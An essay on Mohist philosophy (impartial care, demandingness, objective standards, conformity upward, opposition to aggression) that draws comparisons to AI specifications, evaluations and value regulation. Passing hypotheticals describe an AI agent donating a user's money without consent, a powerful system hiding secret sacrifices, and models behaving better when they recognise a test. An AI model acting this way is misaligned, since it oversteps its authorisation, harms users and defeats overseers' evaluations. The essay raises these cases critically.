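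The Later Mohists held that a robber is a person, but that killing a robber is not "killing a person" in the sense their ethics condemns. But they added that if one of two men is a robber and nobody knows which, it would be wrong to hate them both.

Kim thinks innocent people could lose their place as well. The main evidence is a line about a case where ceasing to love Huo and Zang, who stand for any two ordinary people, would benefit the world. Ian Johnston translates the ending as a rhetorical question, "can one not do away with it?", which implies that one must stop loving them. Chris Fraser translates it as the opposite, a statement that one cannot do away with it. The grammar allows both. Kim prefers Johnston's version because the rest of the *Mozi* puts the world's benefit first, and cites another line in which, although all are loved equally, "one may be chosen and killed". Kim suspects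 that only a very large benefit would justify this.

The passage contrasting killing oneself with killing another is the hardest for Kim to explain, since it seems to say that people may sacrifice their own lives but not someone else's. Kim replies that it concerns how people should describe their aims, not what they may do, and that the Mohists clearly approved of some killing, such as executions and defensive war. But criminals and invaders are not innocent, so these cases do not show that the Mohists would have sacrificed Huo. Kim's reading is possible and fits the Mohists' general outlook, but one ambiguous line in a damaged chapter is weak evidence for it.

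### Is Mohism a safe guide for a powerful system?

Mohism and Bentham's theory both risk sacrificing a few people for many others, but Kim describes a difference that would make the Mohist version worse. A follower of Bentham can sacrifice someone while still counting that person's suffering in full. The Mohists, as Kim describes them, thought it made no sense to love someone while aiming to kill him, so they stopped loving the people they aimed to kill.

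Suppose a flood threatens a city of 10,000 people, and an AI system that controls the sluices can save it only by sending the water through a village of 20. Both theories may tell the system to open the sluices. If it still counts the villagers, it has a reason to warn them, to wait until the last safe minute and to rebuild their houses afterwards. If it has dropped them from its calculation, it has no reason to do any of this, and the harm to the village would give it little reason to check whether the forecast was right.

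A Mohist who judges practices could answer that a system known to sacrifice innocent people would terrify everyone. People would hide from it and lie to it, and order would collapse, so the practice would fail the Mohists' own test. This answer is good for public sacrifices but much weaker for secret ones, which a capable system might be able to arrange. A system that expected to be found out might only conclude that it should hide them better.

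The three goods are therefore an unsafe objective for a powerful system, whichever translation of the line about Huo and Zang is right. They are much safer as questions for people to ask about a system's proposed plans, alongside a firm rule against killing the innocent. Chapter 25 uses them in much this way. It examines a custom's effects on wealth, population and order, and sets out the findings so that the custom's defenders can dispute them.

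## Does impartial benefit ask too much?

People who devote themselves to everyone's benefit may have little left for their own lives. The *Zhuangzi* makes this complaint about Mo Di in its last chapter, chapter 33, while also admiring him. In James Legge's translation (*Tian Xia*, Chinese Text Project), the chapter calls him "one of the best men in the world" and says his idea was good but his practice was wrong.

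### Too harsh for the world

The Mohists who wore the hair off their shins were imitating Yu, a sage king who dug channels in wind and rain to drain a great flood. They dressed in skins and rough shoes, worked day and night, and thought that anyone who could not do the same was no Mohist. The author of chapter 33 objects to this way of life on several grounds:

- People cannot endure it.
- It goes against their hearts. They sing, weep and enjoy themselves, and Mo Di condemned all of this.
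- Mo Di might bear it himself, but the world could not, so it is far from the way of the ancient kings.
- Someone who teaches it to others can hardly love them, and someone who practises it does not love himself.

Mo Di himself shows that at least a few people can endure the Mohist way of life. Much of it probably did go against people's hearts, but so does paying taxes, and reluctance alone does not make a demand wrong. The objection that most people could not endure it is stronger, because the Mohists judged a practice by its results, and a standard that a few people meet and everyone else ignores brings little benefit. Mo Di accepts this test in chapter 16 of the *Mozi*, where he says that even he would disapprove of impartial care if it were useless.

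The same author also criticized Song Xing and Yin Wen, who like the Mohists campaigned against war, for doing too much for others and too little for themselves. They asked for only five pints of rice, which was too little to fill the master and left the disciples hungry.

Mencius objected on different grounds. In passage 7A26, he says that Yang Zhu would not have plucked out one hair to benefit the world, while Mo Di would have rubbed his whole body smooth "from the crown to the heel" (in Legge's translation) to benefit it. Zimo held to a midpoint between them. Mencius thought Zimo was nearer the truth, but said that holding to a midpoint without weighing the circumstances is still clinging to one thing. He hated such clinging because it takes up one point and neglects a hundred others.

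Mencius's objection in the passage would apply even to someone who found Mo Di's total devotion easy, because that person would still be throwing away the other hundred things. Halving the effort would only produce another Zimo. The Later Mohists could answer that they also weighed circumstances, as in the case of losing a finger to save the wrist. But they weighed one benefit or harm against another, and Mencius did not think benefit was all that mattered.

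### Slim waists and burning boats

The *Mozi* records critics of impartial care who grant that it is good but doubt that anyone can practise it. In the Chinese Text Project's *Universal Love II*, they call it "a difficult and distant ideal" and compare it to jumping over a river while carrying Mount Tai. The Mohists reply that nobody has ever done that, whereas the sage kings did practise impartial care. Yu dug channels that helped foreign tribes as well as his own people, and in *Universal Love III*, King Tang offers himself as a sacrifice during a drought. These stories show what exceptional kings can do, but they don't answer the critics' doubt about whether people in general can practise impartial care.

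The Mohists next reply that rulers have gotten people to do much harder things. Lord Ling of Chu liked slim waists, so his courtiers ate one meal a day and had to lean on walls to stand up. Lord Goujian of Yue set fire to a boat, announced that his treasures were inside and beat the drum, and more than a hundred soldiers died in the flames. The Mohists conclude that if rulers can get people to starve and burn, they can surely get them to adopt something that benefits everyone.

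People will clearly suffer a great deal to please a ruler. But Lord Ling could not have seen whether his courtiers cared about strangers, as he could see their waists, so rewards might have produced only a show of concern. The story also shows that a standard people can meet can still be cruel, since going hungry was bad for the courtiers.

Fraser, in *The Ethics of the Mohist “Dialogues”*, gives a more sympathetic account of how people might change. On his reading, the Mohists usually blamed moral failure on a lack of competence rather than a lack of motivation. Someone who fails to do right should keep the same standard and go on practising, as a carpenter who cannot yet saw straight keeps using his marking line. A ruler's job would then be to set the standard as well as to hand out rewards.

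The Mohists also argued that impartial care is less demanding than it seems, because people return it. Hung (2019), in *Mozi's Argumentation and Practical Spirit of "JianAi"*, points out that nothing guarantees this, and that a selfish person has no reason to mind being called ungrateful. Hung thinks the Mohists used the argument to encourage people who already agreed with them. Hung adds that if believers stop requiring impartial care from selfish people, it can no longer be called impracticable, since selfish people will happily accept help. That is true, but the believers would then have to provide all the impartial care themselves.

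Mo Di seems to have accepted this consequence. When a friend advised him to give up because nobody else was doing right, he replied that if a man has ten sons and nine sit idle, the tenth must work harder. Suppose a village dyke needs 100 days of work to repair. If all 50 households help, each owes two days, but if only five help, each owes 20. The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that nobody's duty should grow because others shirk. His view is fairer to the five households, but the village floods if they each stop after two days.

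### Neighbours and members

How much Mohism demanded depended partly on its audience. According to Fraser, the core chapters of the *Mozi* ask ordinary people to avoid theft and violence, do their own jobs conscientiously, share any surplus, and help orphans and old people without children. This amounts to being a decent relative and neighbour.

The dialogues in books 46 to 49 are stricter. They describe doing right as working for others and sharing wealth with them, and do not specify that the labour or wealth should be surplus or that others should reciprocate. Would-be sages must think when silent, teach when speaking and work when acting, which leaves no time for anything else. Fraser suggests that these books were a handbook of discipline for committed members, like that of a religious order. He finds the ideal understandable amid war and hunger but narrow for people who face neither.

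Hung recounts a story about one such member, Qin Huali, who served Mo Di for three years, until his hands and feet were calloused and his face was black, and never dared to ask for anything. Mo Di felt sorry for him and brought him wine and dried meat. When Mo Di asked what he wanted, Qin asked to learn how to defend cities. Mo Di's pity suggests that even the founder thought a follower could do too much.

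Dividing the audience in this way answers much of the complaint in chapter 33, but Kim points out that if only sages had to be benevolent, everyone else could care about other people merely for their usefulness, as they care about horses. Kim therefore proposes that everyone should strive for benevolence, even if very few achieve it. This fits Fraser's carpenter, who can fall short of the line without disgrace as long as he keeps trying to follow it.

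### A pond and a weapons laboratory

In the preliminary notes *Mohism, Ruism, and Effective Altruism*, Kokotajlo judges Mo Di's system to be "about as demanding as Peter Singer's". Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) argues that a passer-by ought to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even though it will muddy their clothes. Singer explains this by the principle that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance ought to do so. The principle applies no matter how far away the person in need is or how many others could help. Followed strictly, it requires people to give to famine relief until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped others.

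To support the comparison with Singer, Kokotajlo cites a line from the *Mozi* about people who never hold back any of their strength. Singer meant his principle for everyone, but that line describes the benevolent, so on Fraser's account it fits committed Mohists better than their neighbours.

The philosopher Bernard Williams criticized this kind of theory in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but needs work to support his family, and is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Under a theory that counts only results, George should probably accept. Williams thought following such a theory would undermine George's integrity, because he would have to set aside the convictions his life is built on whenever doing so produced better results.

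Williams's objection is closer to Mencius than to the *Zhuangzi*, since Williams is not worried about how tired or poor George will be. The objection has less force against Mo Di, who built his life on benefiting the world, but it becomes serious when he expects the same of people who built their lives on something else. These comparisons between Williams and the Chinese texts are inferences.

Effective altruists, who look for ways to do the most good with their time and money, have mostly replied by asking for less. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, defines effective altruism without specifying how much anyone must sacrifice. Giving What We Can, which he started with Toby Ord in 2009, asks members to pledge at least 10% of their income. Singer himself, in *The Life You Can Save* (2009), proposed a public standard of about 5% for comfortably off people and more for the rich,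 partly because more people would meet it.

A Mohist could approve of that reasoning. Suppose one person in 100 would agree to give half their income, while 20 would agree to give 5%. If everyone earns the same, asking for 5% raises twice as much. But a flat percentage has the fault Mencius found in Zimo, because 10% may be a great deal for a nurse in debt and very little for a banker. Singer's sliding scale is better in this respect.

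*Long-term influence and movement growth*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the decline of Mohism as a possible warning to effective altruism but cautions against drawing much from a few ancient examples. The caution is right, because Mohism's demands were at most one cause of its decline.

### An agent with nothing to give up

Much of the objection depends on facts about human lives. An AI system has no body to wear out and no children to neglect, and as far as anyone knows, it loses nothing by working all night. The complaint that people cannot endure Mo Di's life therefore has little force when applied to AI. This application to AI and the comparisons with the Chinese texts that follow are inferences.

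Williams's objection is harder to dismiss. Suppose a user asks an AI model to help design a nerve agent and argues that a more careless model will help if this one refuses. A model that counted only results would be in George's position and might help. Developers who train it to refuse anyway give it something that works like George's conviction. They have good reason to do so even if the model has no life of its own to protect, because people need to know what it will refuse.

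The burden can also fall on other people. Suppose a woman has saved 2,000 for a holiday and gives an AI agent access to her account to book it. Singer would try to persuade her to donate the money, and she could ignore him, but a fully impartial agent might donate it without her consent.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, describes a similar conflict. In their surveys, people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger group, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred cars that protected the passengers for their own use.

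The holidaymaker's loss cannot by itself settle whether impartial benefit asks too much. In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), David Sobel argues that people who call a theory too demanding count the giver's loss but overlook what the person in need loses when help is refused. If the agent books the holiday, a child somewhere may go without a malaria net. The better objection is that the money belongs to the holidaymaker and she did not authorise the agent to give it away. Doing so would wrong her, just as a burglar would wrong her by donating her savings to an excellent charity.

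Other people can lose out even when nobody's property is involved. An AI system that assigned operating theatres purely to maximise total benefit might postpone the same man's hip operation every week because someone else always needed the slot slightly more. Each decision could be reasonable, yet the man might never walk properly again. A limit on waiting times would protect him but somewhat reduce the total benefit.

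### Living up to a machine

An AI system that never gives away anything belonging to its users could still make them feel that they ought to do so themselves. Lord Ling's courtiers went hungry because he liked slim waists, and a machine that never tires could similarly become the standard for people. For example, a charity whose AI caseworker answers messages at three in the morning might start to think its human staff are not trying.

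Advice is another way this could happen. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave people ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice shifted their judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. The chatbot is now old, and the dilemmas were hypothetical. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) found some resistance to such advice. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and trusted both kinds less when the advisers appealed to the greatest total benefit. Neither study tested whether months of advice would make people feel guilty about ordinary pleasures.

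When a user asks a chatbot how much to give to charity, the chatbot should tell her about Singer's argument, since she may agree with it. But it should distinguish what it thinks everyone owes from what an unusually committed person might choose. Fraser's reading of the *Mozi* suggests that the Mohists made a similar distinction. The chatbot should also ask about debts and dependants before naming a figure.

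### If the machine has interests

Finally, the AI system itself may give something up. Nobody knows whether any current system has experiences or interests that matter morally. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), discuss future systems that deserve as much moral consideration as people do. They warn against building such a system to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its makers, and argue that it should have self-respect and the freedom to explore other values.

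Steve Petersen had defended the opposite view in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007). He argued that people do not wrong a robot by letting it do the laundry if it truly wants to. This is much less plausible for a system whose makers gave it the desire to work so that they could use it up, because its contentment would then be poor evidence that it was well treated. Qin Huali did not complain either, so Mo Di had to look at his hands to see how he was faring. Developers who have trained a model to be agreeable would also need evidence other than its own reports, such as signs in its internal workings, though nobody yet knows which signs would be reliable.

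Counting AI interests could also make impartial benefit far more demanding for people. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) suggest that some digital minds might get much more well-being than people from the same resources, and that there could be enormous numbers of them. A strict follower of Singer might then have to give almost everything to machines. The three Mohist goods would raise a similar problem if copies of an AI system counted towards the population, since a data centre could add a million members overnight.

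## Objective standards, the three tests and a single moral authority

The Mohists asked so much of people that they had to show their demands were more than one school's opinion. They modeled their standards on craftsmen's tools. If two wheelwrights disagree about whether a wheel is round, they can check it with a compass, regardless of who is older or has the higher rank.

### From the compass to Heaven

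Chapter 4 of the *Mozi* lists five tools that artisans use as standards: the set square, the compass, the string for straight lines, the plumb line and the level. Unskilled artisans cannot match these standards as skilled ones can, but they still do better work with the tools than without them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's translation, rulers who govern without any such standard are "less discriminating than the hundred artisans".

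The Mohists reject custom as the standard. In chapter 25, they describe a country east of Yue where people ate their first-born sons and abandoned their widowed grandmothers, and regarded both practices as proper. In chapter 4, they also reject parents as models. Few parents are benevolent, they argue, so if everyone copied their own, most people would be copying someone who was not benevolent. They reject teachers and rulers for the same reason. That leaves Heaven, whose conduct is "broad and impartial", whose favours create no debt and whose light never fades.

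This argument requires the Mohists to know that most parents are not benevolent, so they must already have some idea of benevolence before they find the standard that is supposed to identify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they would have defended Heaven as the standard by appealing to independent criteria, such as impartiality and reliability. If so, the theory rests on those criteria, and Heaven is mainly a vivid example of them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Graham, Fung Yu-lan and Benjamin Schwartz thought the Mohists' basic standard was benefit, while others, including David Soles, thought it was Heaven's will.

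The circularity is a less serious problem than it first seems. People could tell a wheel from a brick before anyone made a compass, and the compass then helped them judge wheels that were nearly round. Similarly, someone can recognise a cruel father without a theory and still want a standard for harder cases.

It is harder to explain how anyone knows what Heaven wants. The Mohists reasoned that Heaven feeds everyone and must therefore care for everyone. But droughts and floods also reach everyone, so the weather is evidence that Heaven has no favourites but poor evidence of its goodwill. Chapter 5 of the *Laozi* describes a Heaven that is just as impartial and cares for nothing.

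Heaven is also hard to copy because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody can feed the whole world every morning. People would have to imitate its fairness rather than its reach, and they could easily disagree about what fairness requires. Two officials who both want to be as fair as Heaven may still disagree about whether to sell the common pasture, whereas two wheelwrights with one compass will agree on whether a wheel is round.

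### Fate and ghosts on trial

The Mohists judged doctrines by three tests: precedent, experience and results. Chapter 35 calls these a doctrine's root, source and use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts four tests because chapter 36 adds the will of Heaven. Chapter 36 also leaves sight and hearing off its list, though it later uses them. Chapter 37 compares arguing without agreed standards to telling the time with a sundial on a spinning potter's wheel.

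The Mohists used the tests to reject fatalism, the belief that effort makes no difference, and to defend belief in ghosts who reward the good and punish the wicked.

| Test | Fatalism | Ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Fails: sage kings brought order to the same society in which tyrants brought chaos, so policy mattered | Passes: the sage kings honoured ghosts |
| Seen and heard | Fails: nobody has ever seen or heard fate | Passes: many people report seeing ghosts |
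| Results | Fails: believers stop working and stop trying to be good | Passes: fear of ghosts deters crime |

The comparison of kings and tyrants is the best argument in the table, because it keeps the conditions the same and changes only the ruler. A fatalist could reply that fate made the tyrants govern badly, but if fate can explain every outcome, no evidence could count against fatalism, which is a weakness of its own. The appeal to the senses is much weaker, because it rejects fate on the grounds that nobody has seen it, and nobody has seen a debt either, though debts exist.

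The same test too easily supports belief in ghosts. In one story in chapter 31, King Xuan of Zhou executes an innocent minister, Du Bo. Three years later, while the king is hunting with a huge retinue, Du Bo appears at noon in a chariot and shoots him dead. The Mohists stress that everyone present saw it and that the chronicles of Zhou recorded it. But a thousand witnesses who appear in one chronicle are only one source, the chronicler, and the test counts reports whether or not they are independent.

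The tests can also conflict, which the Mohists seem to have overlooked. A practice of the sage kings might do harm in a later age, or a false belief might do good. Chapter 31 comes close to the second case when Mo Di treats the results of a doctrine as more important than its truth. He argues that people should sacrifice to ghosts even if there are none, because the food and wine are not wasted when families and neighbours gather to enjoy them.

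One defence is that the tests were for guiding conduct, not for establishing facts. Hansen goes further and reads them as tests of whether a way of speaking is appropriate. Other scholars, including Graham, have criticised that view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts only part of it, since the Mohists admitted that a useful doctrine might not match the facts. Whichever reading is right, a burglar cares whether there is really a ghost in the house, and the doctrine will not stop him if he decides that there isn't. The encyclopedia argues that the Mohists' own aims gave them reason to put evidence first, because moral education and law enforcement would probably prevent more crime in the long run than fear of ghosts that nobody meets.

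AI developers could face the same temptation. A health chatbot might exaggerate the dangers of smoking because frightened smokers are more likely to quit. The exaggeration would pass the test of results until the smokers found out. They might then also ignore what the chatbot told them about vaccines. This application of the tests is an inference, as are the other comparisons between Mohism and AI below.

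### What a specification can and cannot measure

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that people outside the company should be able to read, inspect and argue about it, and that a clear target helps them tell a fault from a deliberate choice. The Mohist compass had the same merit. If a model refuses a request, the user can look up the relevant passage and see whether the refusal was a mistake.

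The Spec teaches partly by example. To illustrate being non-judgmental, it compares two answers to a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. One starts on the plan, while the other raises ethical questions first, which the Spec marks as a violation. A Mohist would have recognised this way of teaching people to compare a new case with a model.

The Mohists also knew that a person can recite a standard without being able to apply it. In chapter 47, Mo Di says that a blind man can correctly state that white is bright and black is dark, but does not know white from black, because he cannot pick the white objects out of a mixture. A language model might recite a rule against flattery and then flatter the next user. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's equivalent of the sorting test, a set of scenarios that measures how well models follow the Spec.

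The models do not yet fully follow the document. OpenAI gives several reasons: training can lag behind changes to the document, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then give wrong answers when the situation changes.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, whereas a wheel does not change shape when someone measures it with a compass. The current Spec partly addresses this problem. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the Spec instructs the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation.

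A carpenter can use a compass to check that a table is round, but not whether the customer needed a round table. Similarly, a high score on OpenAI's scenarios shows that a model follows the Spec, not that the Spec is right. In October 2026, as Mowshowitz notes with regret, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the top level of authority, where no user can change it, to a level where users can. A model could have scored perfectly under both versions, and the scores would not have shown which version was better. OpenAI accepts the general point in its account of the Spec, where it writes of ethics and values, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make."

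### One morality from top to bottom

Somebody therefore has to choose the standard and get others to accept it. The Mohists explained who in their doctrine of conformity upward, in chapters 11 to 13:

1. Before there were rulers, everyone had their own idea of what was right, so ten people had ten moralities.
2. Each person approved of their own morality and condemned everyone else's.
3. Families broke up, and people injured one another with water, fire and poison. They let spare food rot instead of sharing it, and kept useful knowledge to themselves.
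4. This happened because nobody had the authority to unify their moral judgments.
5. The worthiest person in the world therefore became the Son of Heaven, the ruler over all the states. He appointed dukes and lords, and they appointed officials below them, down to the heads of villages.
6. Everyone now adopts the judgments of the person above them, and the Son of Heaven adopts Heaven's.

The third step does not follow from the second. Two neighbours can each think the other's family funerals disgraceful and still share a plough. Disagreement leads to violence when people also feel bound to stop what they condemn, or when they must decide something together, such as where to dig a canal. Preventing violence could then require much less agreement than the Mohists thought. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, a society may need agreement on a limited set of rules, such as those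 against murder and theft, but the Mohists seem to have wanted agreement on every judgment of right and wrong.

The fifth step has a different gap. Ten people with ten moralities would presumably have ten ideas of who was worthiest, and the *Mozi* does not explain how they settled on one. If they all valued order enough to accept a ruler, they already shared an important value, and their original disagreement was less complete than the story requires.

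Thomas Hobbes gave a better-known account of life without government in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people fight mainly because they compete for the same things and fear one another, and that they escape by agreeing to obey a sovereign with nearly absolute power. The Mohists blamed the fighting on sincere moral conviction, described no such agreement, and put Heaven above the ruler. The two causes call for different remedies. Selfish rivals may stop fighting if each gets a reasonable share, as the two firms with the warehouse would, but a share will not satisfy someone who believes the other firm is wicked.

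### Who corrects the Son of Heaven?

In his first order, the Son of Heaven requires his subjects to adopt the judgments of those above them, but also to report any good or bad conduct they hear of, recommend people below them who do well, and admonish their superiors when they make mistakes. He rewards those who do this and punishes those who don't. He also forbids people to band together against those above them.

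Reporting gives the ruler a great deal of power. In chapter 12, the Mohists boast that because others told him what they saw and heard, he could reward or punish a person far away before that person's neighbours knew what had happened. People therefore thought he had supernatural sight and hearing.

Admonition is supposed to balance this power, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it to defend the Mohists against the charge that they wanted blind obedience. But admonition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the order. A villager who has truly adopted the district head's judgments will not notice his mistakes unless she also has a standard of her own. Chapter 13 helps supply one, because it tells people to promote care and benefit for the clan, the state and the world, and not only to agree with their superiors. A villager could then object that a new tax was making people hungry,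 even if the district head called it just.

However, she would have to object alone to someone who controlled her rewards and punishments. The Mohists believed a corrupt ruler's system would collapse because his subjects would start to unite against him. If so, the last human safeguard is for subjects to unite, which the ruler has ordered everyone to punish.

Only Heaven ranks above the ruler. In chapter 11, it sends whirlwinds and bitter rain when people follow the Son of Heaven but not Heaven itself. Storms are very bad feedback because they also strike well-governed countries, do not show which policy was wrong, and ruin farmers long before they affect the ruler. He can also always say that Heaven is angry with somebody else. The idea that he answers to a higher standard is still valuable because it allows his subjects to say that he is wrong, which would be a contradiction if he were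 the source of right and wrong.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's models rank instructions by where they come from, though they do not pick the worthiest person and copy his judgments. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec sets out the order (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
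| System | OpenAI | Root |
| Developer | Businesses that build products on the model, and some defaults in the Spec | Root and system |
| User | People using the product, and some defaults in the Spec | Root, system and developer |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Any of the above, even by implication |

A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly overridden the guideline against swearing. When two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

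OpenAI changes the document often. Its *Model Release Notes* record that the root level became separate from the system level in September 2025, and that an August 2026 update covered teenagers' relationships with chatbots, among other subjects. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that this version puts faithfulness to human intent first and adds minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Mowshowitz, the ranking of instructions did not fundamentally change.

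The chain of command looks Mohist, but it governs much less of life. The Mohists left villagers almost no judgments to make for themselves. OpenAI says it imposes root rules, most of which are prohibitions, only where it thinks them necessary, and it leaves everything else to developers and users. The company also does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. OpenAI explains that training a model to obey only the instructions it thought good for society would put the company in the position of judging morality very broadly. A Mohist would find this restriction strange, since in chapter 13 everyone is meant to promote the benefit of the world.

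OpenAI's reason is sound within limits, but the company still makes many moral judgments. Its defaults matter too, because most people probably never change them. A default on how to discuss abortion could influence far more conversations than a root rule on nerve agents.

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses an earlier version, observed that whoever occupies the top level can change the other rules. That is still true of OpenAI, which writes the document. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final wording. OpenAI also invites public comments and says it has made many changes in response. People outside the company can therefore admonish it but have no vote. This gives them only weak control, although one of the Spec's own principles is that "humanity should be in control"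 of how AI behaviour is shaped.

Mowshowitz reports that under the current version of the Spec, the model can admonish too: it should flag disagreements with decisions people have made, while supporting their attempts to correct it or shut it down. Like Anthropic's constitution, this puts human oversight ahead of the model's judgment. But the villager's problem recurs, because a model trained on the Spec is more likely to agree with it and so less likely to notice the Spec's mistakes. OpenAI could learn more by also asking people who dislike the Spec, or models trained on a different document.

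### Governments that set values

China has gone furthest in telling companies which values their models should express. Haslett and colleagues note that the government requires Chinese language models to embed socialist values. This requirement comes from the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. The measures require providers to uphold the core socialist values, and they ban content that incites people to overthrow the state.

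A technical document of February 2024 turned this into something closer to an objective standard. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model may also refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass by making it refuse everything. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The test is public and repeatable, which the Mohists would have liked, but it leaves no room to ask whether the values are the right ones. The state did listen to some criticism earlier, when it published the measures in draft and softened several before they took effect.

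The requirement does not seem to have made the models answer like Chinese people in general. On one of the two surveys that Haslett and colleagues used, Chinese and American models both leaned towards American answers. The Chinese models leaned slightly less, but the difference was only about a tenth the size of the shared lean. On the other survey there was no clear difference. Neither survey asked directly about the core socialist values. A likely explanation is that companies train their models to pass the state's checks on particular topics, while the models' other answers are shaped by text that developers everywhere use.

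In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral, and that December agencies received guidance on writing these requirements into contracts. Companies can still sell other models to the public. The order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology to keep out of AI, so it takes one side of a political dispute while requiring neutrality. The *Zhuangzi*'s doubts about whether a judge can be neutral apply here, although asking a model not to invent facts is reasonable whoever is in power.

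The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly limits harm and imposes procedures. It prohibits AI systems that manipulate people in ways that cause serious harm, and it requires the developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general models for breaking the rules. The Act cites fundamental rights but contains little about which opinions a chatbot may express.

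For a company that sells its model in all three places, national law is in practice a level above root. The levels cannot all agree, because the three governments want different things and no authority ranks above them. The Mohists would see this as the first step of their argument again, with states in place of individuals, and would look for a Son of Heaven to unify them. Whether unifying them would be wise depends on what uniform values are good for.

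### When one set of values helps

Some rules work because everyone follows the same one. Self-driving cars from different companies need to follow the same rule about who goes first at a crossing, and it hardly matters whether the rule favors the car on the left or the one on the right. Two AI agents negotiating a contract need the same definition of acceptance. In such cases disagreement itself causes the harm, as the Mohists said, and an authority will do good by picking almost any rule.

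Other judgments can be wrong however many people share them. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to decide which patients can safely wait, and each system has a 1% chance of misjudging a certain rare illness. If the systems are independent, on average one hospital gets it wrong, and its doctors may notice that patients with the illness do better elsewhere. If all the hospitals use the same model, there is a 99% chance that none gets it wrong and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of failures is the same, but when every hospital gets it wrong, doctors have no better results elsewhere to compare with their own.

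Independence also makes advice better. Three advisers who are each right 80% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, will be right about 90% of the time if they go by majority vote:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If an adviser is right 80% of the time, three copies of it are too. Their agreement, however confident, doesn't make them more likely to be right, and the same is true of the thousand witnesses to Du Bo's ghost.

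Models from different companies are not necessarily independent. The 20 models that Haslett and colleagues tested came from companies in two rival countries, and they all leaned the same way. A regulator who took their agreement on a moral question as confirmation might be counting one opinion 20 times. Surveys of attitudes cannot show how often the models would make the same mistakes in practice. To find out, researchers would have to give models from different companies the same difficult cases and check whether they fail on the same ones.

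Uniform rules therefore make most sense where people have to coordinate, or where nearly every moral view agrees and one exception could be disastrous. A ban on helping anyone make a nerve agent meets the second condition, but a single view on how much to spend on a funeral meets neither. A model that promoted that view to every family would repeat the Mohists' mistake on a larger scale than was possible for them.

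Even a good uniform rule can make a model refuse people it should help, such as a nurse who asks about fatal doses. Developers can limit the damage by trying a new rule in a small share of conversations first and comparing those with the rest. They should also have people who did not write the rule examine the refusals, since a reviewer model trained on the same specification might approve the same mistakes.

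## Condemning aggression and engineering for defence

Confucians and Mohists both condemned theft and murder, and in chapter 17 of the *Mozi* the Mohists argue that anyone who does so must also condemn conquest. W. P. Mei's translation, in the Chinese Text Project's *Book 5*, begins with a man who steals peaches and plums from an orchard. He does wrong because he injures someone else for his own profit. Stealing dogs, pigs and chickens is worse because it injures the owner more, and taking horses and oxen is worse still. Killing an innocent man for his clothes, spear and sword is the worst of these crimes. Gentlemen condemn all of them, yet they praise a ruler who attacks a whole state. The Mohists compare them to someone who calls a little black "black" and a lot of it "white".

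In chapter 17, the Mohists argue that if one murder deserves one death sentence, a hundred murders deserve a hundred. This is a strong argument against rulers who executed robbers at home while plundering neighbouring states. But it works only if the victims are innocent, because the Mohists accepted the execution of criminals. A ruler could therefore reply that the state he is invading deserves to be punished.

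### What a conquest costs

Chapters 18 and 19 add an appeal to the attacker's own interest. No season suits a war, since winter is too cold, summer is too hot, a spring campaign takes farmers from sowing and an autumn one takes them from the harvest. Weapons break and rot, oxen come home thin or not at all, and soldiers die of hunger and sickness on the road. Thousands die in capturing even a small walled city. The large states already have thousands of empty towns and more land than they can farm, so they are sacrificing people, who are already scarce, for land they don't need.

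Defenders of war pointed out that four states, Chu, Yue, Qi and Jin, had started small and grown enormous by conquest. Mo Di compares them to the few patients who recover when a doctor gives ten thousand people the same drug, and says that no good son would give that drug to his parents. Chapter 19 says that more than ten thousand states had once existed and only these four remained.

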